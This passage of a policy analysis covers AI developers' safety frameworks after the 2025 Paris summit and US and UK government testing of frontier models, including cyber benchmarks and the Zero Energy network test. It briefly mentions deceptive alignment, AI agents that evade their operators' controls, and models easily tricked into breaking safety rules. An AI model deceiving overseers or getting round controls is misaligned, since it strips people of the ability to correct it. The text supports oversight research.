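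A company's stated reasons for changing a safety policy are useful evidence, but they can mislead. A company that kept a promise only to avoid regulation has little reason to admit it, so politics may have played a part even if the company doesn't mention it. Blaming politicians or rivals is also more flattering than admitting that safety had become too expensive. A stated reason is more convincing when giving it harmed the company, or when it matches what the company told regulators and investors at the time.

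## The Paris summit as a political signal and as a deadline

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Trump administration, then three weeks old, used it to present its AI policy to other governments. The summit was also the deadline for companies that had made the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework. Several companies therefore published new safety promises within days of a speech in which US Vice-President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives that they were too cautious about AI.

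### How safety lost its place on the agenda

The British government called the first meeting in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The organisers of the second, in Seoul, dropped "safety" from the title and gave the subject less attention in the discussions, according to *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* by IFOW, a British institute that studies work. Many speakers at a fringe event welcomed the change because it made room for harms that AI was already causing.

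Seoul still produced agreements on severe risks. Besides the companies' pledge, 27 nations promised to develop shared thresholds for dangerous models, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But in the declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), governments already called the next meeting, in France, the "AI Action Summit". They chose that name by May 2024, more than five months before Trump won the election.

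President Macron chose innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and wide access to AI as the summit's main themes, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity. Washington's new policy suited an agenda the French had already drawn up, so the summit's move away from safety is weak evidence of American influence.

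### What Vance told the summit

Vance spoke on 11 February, in his first foreign address as vice-president. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". According to the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four main points:

- The administration would keep American AI technology the "gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the partner that other countries choose.
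- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to remain free of ideological bias, and the administration would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive, and the administration would give workers a say in its major policy decisions.

In the best-known line of the speech, Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he added that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", but that "focus matters", without saying which concerns he would keep. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, which is also the aim of the security measures in companies' safety frameworks.

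Vance also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. A large developer that wanted binding safety rules could now expect the administration to question its motives.

Vance also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He named the EU's Digital Services Act, which deals with online content, and its data protection law, but not its AI Act. He did not mention the Seoul commitments or safety frameworks, and he did not ask any company to change its policy. If the speech influenced company policies, it did so indirectly, by signaling to developers that the United States would resist international rules that restricted them.

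Supporters and critics both saw a break with the earlier summits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. Nover (2025) wrote in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that Vance had put innovation above regulation and international accords. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported a widening three-way rift over AI, which critics warned could lead to lasting progress or humanity's downfall.

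### The statement that the US and UK refused to sign

The AI Action Summit in Paris closed with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which dealt only with civil uses of AI. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. China signed, although it had not signed the Seoul declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

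The refusals are hard to interpret as a rejection of AI safety, because the statement contained so little about it. The newsletter Transformer had obtained a draft dated 30 January, which barely mentioned AI risks. Transformer's *Leaked* quoted experts who called the draft a "wasted opportunity", and it predicted that American officials would not sign. A government could have refused to sign such a text because it wanted fewer international commitments or because it wanted stronger ones. Signatories described the statement more favourably. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presented it as building on the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul.

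The missing signatures changed little for developers, because the Seoul pledge did not depend on the Paris statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, but it also kept enlarging the list of companies that had accepted the pledge. The 7 February update added 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, bringing the total from sixteen to twenty.

### Who met the deadline

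The companies had until 10 February to publish their frameworks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Soon after the summit, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed published frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories, including a draft from xAI. Seven had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its own devices.

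NVIDIA soon published a framework, which brought METR's count to twelve in March 2025. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. The count was still twelve in December 2025, the latest figure, so the publications clustered around the deadline and then stopped.

The political turn does not easily explain why the remaining eight signatories never published a safety policy, because most of them are outside the United States. American companies were the most exposed to Washington's new policy, yet nine of the eleven American signatories had published by December 2025, compared with three of the nine others. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

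METR's count measures only whether a document exists. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, also checked whether the documents covered everything the companies had promised. It found that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. METR's early list includes ten of the sixteen, so at least four companies had published a framework that the Midas Project considered incomplete. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

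### What the new frameworks promised

Meta published its first framework on 3 February, and Google DeepMind released the second version of its framework the next day. Microsoft, Amazon, the Emirati company G42 and the Canadian company Cohere also published first frameworks around the summit. METR's December 2025 list shows no updates to these companies' first frameworks or to NVIDIA's, so METR's comparison from that month shows what they originally promised.

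| Company | Dangers covered | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Biological threats; cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
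| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; large-scale discrimination | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discriminatory outputs; insecure code | No | No | No |

Meta made the firmest promise of the group. It wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. One scenario it wanted to prevent was a small group with low or moderate skills carrying out complex biological work. But a model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that it was unclear how to interpret "uniquely". On one reading, Meta could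 release a dangerous model because a rival's model already offered the same help. The Center also criticised Meta for covering only deliberate misuse and leaving out AI agents, which can act on their own. Meta promised only "commercially practicable" measures to protect a critical model from theft.

Microsoft graded each capability as low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model would count as high for weapons if it meaningfully helped someone with a general science education make a known weapon. Microsoft described these thresholds in words rather than test scores to stay flexible while the science of assessing risk was still developing. Amazon promised to apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed a threshold, which leaves the company to decide what is appropriate.

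Cohere met the deadline with a framework that had no capability thresholds, although thresholds were the central promise of the Seoul pledge. The framework focused on harms that existing models could cause.

Later in 2025, xAI replaced its draft with a version that listed thresholds and procedures it "may utilize" to manage malicious use and loss of control. That wording does not commit the company to using them.

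### Whether the summit softened commitments

Most of these companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere, published their first frameworks in February 2025. They had no earlier framework to weaken, so each new one added commitments, however modest. The companies might have written stricter frameworks under a different US government, but there are no earlier versions to compare.

Of the three companies whose policies served as models in 2024, only Google DeepMind revised its text for the summit. OpenAI's framework was still the 2023 beta when METR compiled its early list. Google DeepMind's first version had left the choice of safeguards open. According to Google's *Responsible AI*, the revision recommended where security against theft of model weights most needed to be strong and set out a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities in released products. It also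 began to address deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

Those changes made the framework stricter on paper, but the security levels were recommendations, and Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt some protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones. That warning points to commercial rivalry more than to politics. In the same announcement, Google revised its AI principles and dropped an older pledge on weapons.

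Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) attributes the revision to work with experts since the first version. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the updated framework came ahead of the Paris summit. That timing fits the Seoul deadline, and the additions on security and deception are the opposite of what Vance's speech would have encouraged.

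Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) comes closest to linking a safety policy with the new politics. Meta said it was publishing its framework "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul. In the same post, it described open-source AI as essential to "cementing America's position as a leader" and argued that a balanced approach to risk would keep the country competitive. The post came eleven days after Trump's order on AI dominance, and Meta may have chosen its words to please the administration. The wording helps explain how Meta wanted officials to see its policy, but it is not evidence that Meta loosened any threshold.

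Meta and Google DeepMind had published their safety policies a week before Vance's speech, so the speech itself could have influenced only what companies did next.

A better criticism of the February frameworks is that they were vague, as were the older ones. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median of about 18%. It also found that it was difficult to tell from such texts whether a company had kept its commitments.

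In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used companies' own survey answers to judge that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented their frameworks. It described OpenAI's implementation as in progress and could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had gone.

India was due to host the next summit on 19 and 20 February 2026, according to the ITU report. By July 2026, five months later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause development, according to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta had published its promise to stop development only seventeen months earlier.

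## Government testing of new models in the United States after the AI Safety Institute was renamed

Biden's reporting rule never took effect, so American officials learned what an unreleased AI model could do mainly when its developer chose to show them. NIST's US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was the main body that examined such models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. By then, more developers had agreed to give it access than under Biden, but from June 2026 the public heard much less about its findings.

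### How a pre-deployment test works

In pre-deployment testing, a government body evaluates a model before its public release. In the United States, this begins with a voluntary agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

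The developer gives the testers access to a model for a limited time. For example, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, using a version that did not have all the protections of the public model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explained in May 2026 that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain a good deal of information about them, which someone could extract by stealing or tricking the model.

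The institutes tested o1's abilities in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to carry out on a computer, and had a scientific expert review it as it worked.

In a computer task, software sends the model a description of the goal and of the tools it can use. The model replies with a command. The software runs the command in an isolated environment and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. A model can fail for trivial reasons, such as a badly formatted command, so US AISI and UK AISI (2024) worked in stages:

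1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was.
2. They changed the instructions and the software to fix those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks and made further repairs.
5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote their report.

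For its cyber test, US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions that Stanford University researchers had collected. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program or breaking a code. It had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. US AISI compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

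| US AISI test | o1 | Best of the earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges solved on an average single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| Improving other AI models (100% = the most that humans had achieved) | 48% | 49% |

In the first row, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best earlier model solved 14. The institutes estimated a score's uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks, which gives about 8 percentage points for o1's 45%. That is nearly as large as the 10-point gap between the models, but o1's lead was probably real because it solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

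In biology, o1 did about as well as the earlier models on multiple-choice research questions. It did better when the testers gave it specialist software, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

The institutes warned that their results might understate what the model could do. They had little time, expected users to discover techniques they had missed, and had spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it.

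Several federal agencies see the test results. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read the records of the model's attempts at the cyber challenges, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. OpenAI received the institutes' findings before it released the model. The institutes published them on 18 December, 13 days after the release, except for UK AISI's findings on biology. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentioned the government tests but did not include the results.

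The testers do not decide whether a developer may release a model. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their results did not indicate whether o1 was safe or fit for release. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that because the agreements are voluntary, a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they did.

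The government can also restrict a model through its power over exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this power to tell Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' restrictions, and the government's new process for classified testing was not yet running.

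### The new name and remit of June 2025

NIST had set up the institute after Biden's 2023 order on AI, so the revocation of that order put the institute's future in doubt. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes significant changes there at the start of Trump's term, when it was expected to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration. Still, in February 2025 the institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced that they would develop new tests together, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

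Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes him as saying that censorship and regulation had been justified as national security measures, and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit them, because its agreements were voluntary and its guidance was advisory.

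Lutnick kept testing in the new remit. CAISI was to evaluate models, write guidance and seek voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also given the job of representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Under Biden, the institute had talked to allied governments about giving companies a level playing field across countries.

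| Subject | Before the renaming | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and biology | Tested in o1 | Named priorities |
| Chemical weapons | Part of a joint task force's agenda | Named priority |
| Software and AI development | Tested in o1 | Not among the priorities that Nextgov lists |
| Marking AI-generated content | A focus of the first director, Elizabeth Kelly | Not among the priorities that Nextgov lists |
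| Censorship by Chinese models | Not part of the o1 test | Tested in DeepSeek's models |
| AI agents that break their operators' rules | Not part of the o1 test | Guidance issued in October 2026 |

The most important subject missing from the 2025 priorities is the ability of AI models to do AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both tied their most demanding capability thresholds to this ability. CAISI's remit did not stop it from testing for it, and it may have done so, but the Commerce Department no longer presented the subject as a main concern.

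NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the joint task force in November 2024, with specialists from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its work included nuclear and radiological dangers, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Trump administration kept the task force, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

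Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the renaming. Its president, Brad Carson, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A year later, The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* described CAISI's mission as standards and industry coordination "rather than safety evaluation". Carson's description fits better, because CAISI continued to evaluate many models.

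### What CAISI published about Chinese models

The evaluations CAISI publicised most after the renaming were of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to hijack or to persuade to break their safety rules, and they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

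NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared models on cost and adoption as well as security. DeepSeek trailed on all three, but its products contributed to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reported that CAISI called Chinese models "adversary AI". CAISI tested DeepSeek again in April 2026 and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

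Unlike the test of o1, CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models came after the models had been released. The findings could help a business choose a supplier, but they could not prompt the developer to fix a model before release. Reports comparing American and Chinese models also suited an administration that had made the race with China the aim of its AI policy. The findings may well be accurate, but they gave the American public little new information for checking American developers' claims about their own models.

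### Five developers and more than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluations before and after release, allow testing in classified environments, and let evaluators from other agencies take part. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the models or give results.

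NIST also announced that the parties had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. The announcement did not list the changed terms, so it is hard to tell whether CAISI gained or lost rights over the two companies' models.

Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded when Reuters asked why. There is no sign that the agreements ended.

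### Directors, reports and money in 2026

CAISI had three leaders in four months. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. In July, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months. The director of NIST then became acting head.

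The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's new executive order on voluntary model testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The officials behind the pause, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally. The executive order gave the job of designing classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, though some officials thought CAISI was already doing that work.

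There was a security case for the pause. The administration had grown worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might show attackers which one to use. But officials can withhold the dangerous parts and publish the rest, as UK AISI had done with its biology findings on o1. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA but wanted it to work with CAISI, and argued that open findings help researchers and American developers.

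By November CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials said anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

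The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is a small sum for a body that has to keep up with five of the world's richest technology developers. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

CAISI continued some public work. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act without instructions and get around their operators' controls, ExecutiveGov reported. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The same month Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 advanced models. A typical model answered about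 half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

The practices cover what developers should do after an incident, and DualChem came from Scale. Neither replaces a government report on what a particular new model can do.

### Whether developers gave more access or less

After the political turn, more developers gave the government access to their models. Two had signed agreements under Biden, and five had by May 2026. The count of more than 40 evaluations is harder to interpret because NIST did not say how many took place before June 2025, how many came before a model's release, or how long the testers had. It is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly CAISI could examine each model.

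Developers had reasons to cooperate even with a government that opposed regulation. The agreements give them advice from specialists in weapons and state hacking, and are much less burdensome than a pause. They may also help prevent stricter rules, the motive economists found in older voluntary agreements. Axios noted that the May announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering oversight, including clearing models before release. The companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the timing alone does not show that this threat persuaded them.

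Carson's 2025 judgement that the core mission had survived still holds for the testing. The centre stayed at NIST and kept its first two partners, and the task force grew. Critics have a stronger case on independence, most of it from 2026. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Some critics fear that officials could change or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Other observers think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

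The institute was never fully independent, because it was part of a department run by a cabinet member and relied on companies for access to their models. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models. Before 2026, outsiders could at least read some of the institute's findings and compare them with what a company said. An informal reporting line matters more when outsiders can't make that comparison, because nobody outside the government would know if an official had altered a result.

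The turn to competitiveness in 2025 does not fully explain this loss. CAISI published its first DeepSeek report four months after its renaming, when the administration was still arguing for lighter rules. The order to stop came in June 2026, when officials had become more worried about dangerous models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration now treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

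Government testing also put little direct pressure on companies to keep their safety frameworks. CAISI measured what models could do, but in the agreements it announced, it did not commit to checking whether developers applied the safeguards their own policies required. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had agreements to let CAISI test their models, and they were three of the four companies that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted for retreating on their pause commitments.

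## Government testing in the United Kingdom after its institute was renamed

The British government's testing body, UK AISI, gave frontier developers a second official tester, one that did not answer to the Trump administration. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name four months later. The British institute continued its work on the most dangerous capabilities, but its access to American models was not guaranteed. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

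### What left the remit and what stayed

Kyle explained the new name in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department would deal with those subjects through other programmes, including one that funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

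Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes Politico's list of changes to the institute's website. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare disappeared, and keeping the public "safe and secure" replaced "public accountability". For company safety policies, that last change could matter more than the institute dropping bias as a focus, because a tester that exists for security can report to ministers in private, whereas public accountability would require it to publish its findings.

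Kyle added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose early work included looking for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which extended its testing to Chinese models that anyone can download.

The institute continued to address weapons, hacking and the risk that people lose control of AI. Kyle warned Onwurah that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it still took seriously the problem of controlling "AGI-like systems", meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The British institute therefore still covered most of the dangers for which developers had written capability thresholds. The priorities that the US Commerce Department announced in June 2025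 did not include loss of control.

### Why ministers preferred "security"

Kyle and Hogarth both had an interest in making the change look small. Kyle called it "the logical next step" and said the institute's work would stay the same. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start.

Transformer attributed the renaming mostly to Trump's election and saw it as an attempt to please him. The timing supports this, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and so does the line about freedom of speech, which addressed one of Vance's complaints at the summit. But Transformer also thought the change had older causes. It argued that tying severe risks to questions of bias had made both politically harder to tackle, and that the British government had protected its work on catastrophic risks by separating them.

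Days before the renaming, Kyle told The Times that he would make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object. This would have placed a legal duty on developers in Britain just as Washington was dropping its own. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models by November 2026.

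### Money, staff and research

The British institute has a much larger budget than CAISI, at roughly $80 million a year. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* in October 2026 that it had "over a hundred" technical staff. The government's page on the AI Security Institute lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, but the institute's own website still describes it as part of the science department.

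Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. It also built Inspect, open-source software for testing AI models, which other governments' institutes use, including the American one. The AI Security Institute's website features a study of how chatbots persuade people, published in the journal Science, and a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. The persuasion study suggests that the institute remained interested in more than weapons and crime.

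Another study compared the hacking ability of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with that of closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but the British study covered only hacking, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict. A shorter gap makes a developer's safeguards less valuable, because a criminal who can't get past the filters on a closed model won't have to wait as long for an open one of similar ability.

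### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of a voluntary arrangement

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

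In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the British government's announcement that the company would "continue to work closely" with the institute on evaluating AI capabilities, but he did not promise to submit every model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model and that the institute was in daily conversation with Anthropic. He did not accuse the company of breaking an agreement.

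Pressure from Washington is a more plausible explanation for the decision than competition between developers. The Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend foreign access to the previous Mythos model only that summer. Competition does not easily explain the decision because OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, before releasing it that same week.

### Washington's request to test first

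On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly been among the officials behind the pause in CAISI's public reports. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) states that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

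A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* nevertheless called the withholding a change of policy. Only weeks earlier, the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the official's account only if US agencies had finished with the model first.

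Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* summarises a Politico report that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the White House request. The evidence was that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the request became public. It is unclear when the White House made the request, so Anthropic may have acted on its own reading of what Washington wanted. ITPro described Anthropic as declining for the second time within a month, but neither company had confirmed this to ITPro. None of these accounts names a model that OpenAI withheld.

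The US government soon relented, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said ministers had worked with the US government and the developers to keep the institute's access. He said a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles III had helped secure the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the change would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on other people's technology.

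Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By then, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for 40 days. Narayan did not make clear whether the institute had since received it. The only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

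| Model | Developer | British institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI | Before release, jointly with the American institute |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic | None at release |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Before release |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn 2026) | Google | Under test by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | OpenAI | Before release, according to OpenAI |

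The episode shows that the US government could reduce outside testing of an American model without changing any law or any company's safety framework. However, the government's stated aim was to protect American systems, and it still wanted the models tested, first by its own agencies. This reasoning differs from the argument for lighter regulation that Vance had made in Paris.

### The Zero Energy test

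On 1 December 2026 the institute published test results for two OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate sections, for general business, management and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated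 computer for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

Each model started on a networked computer loaded with hacking tools but had no password for the company's systems. It had to take control of the research section by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, Zero Energy had no planted attack route, so a model had to discover its own.

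| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
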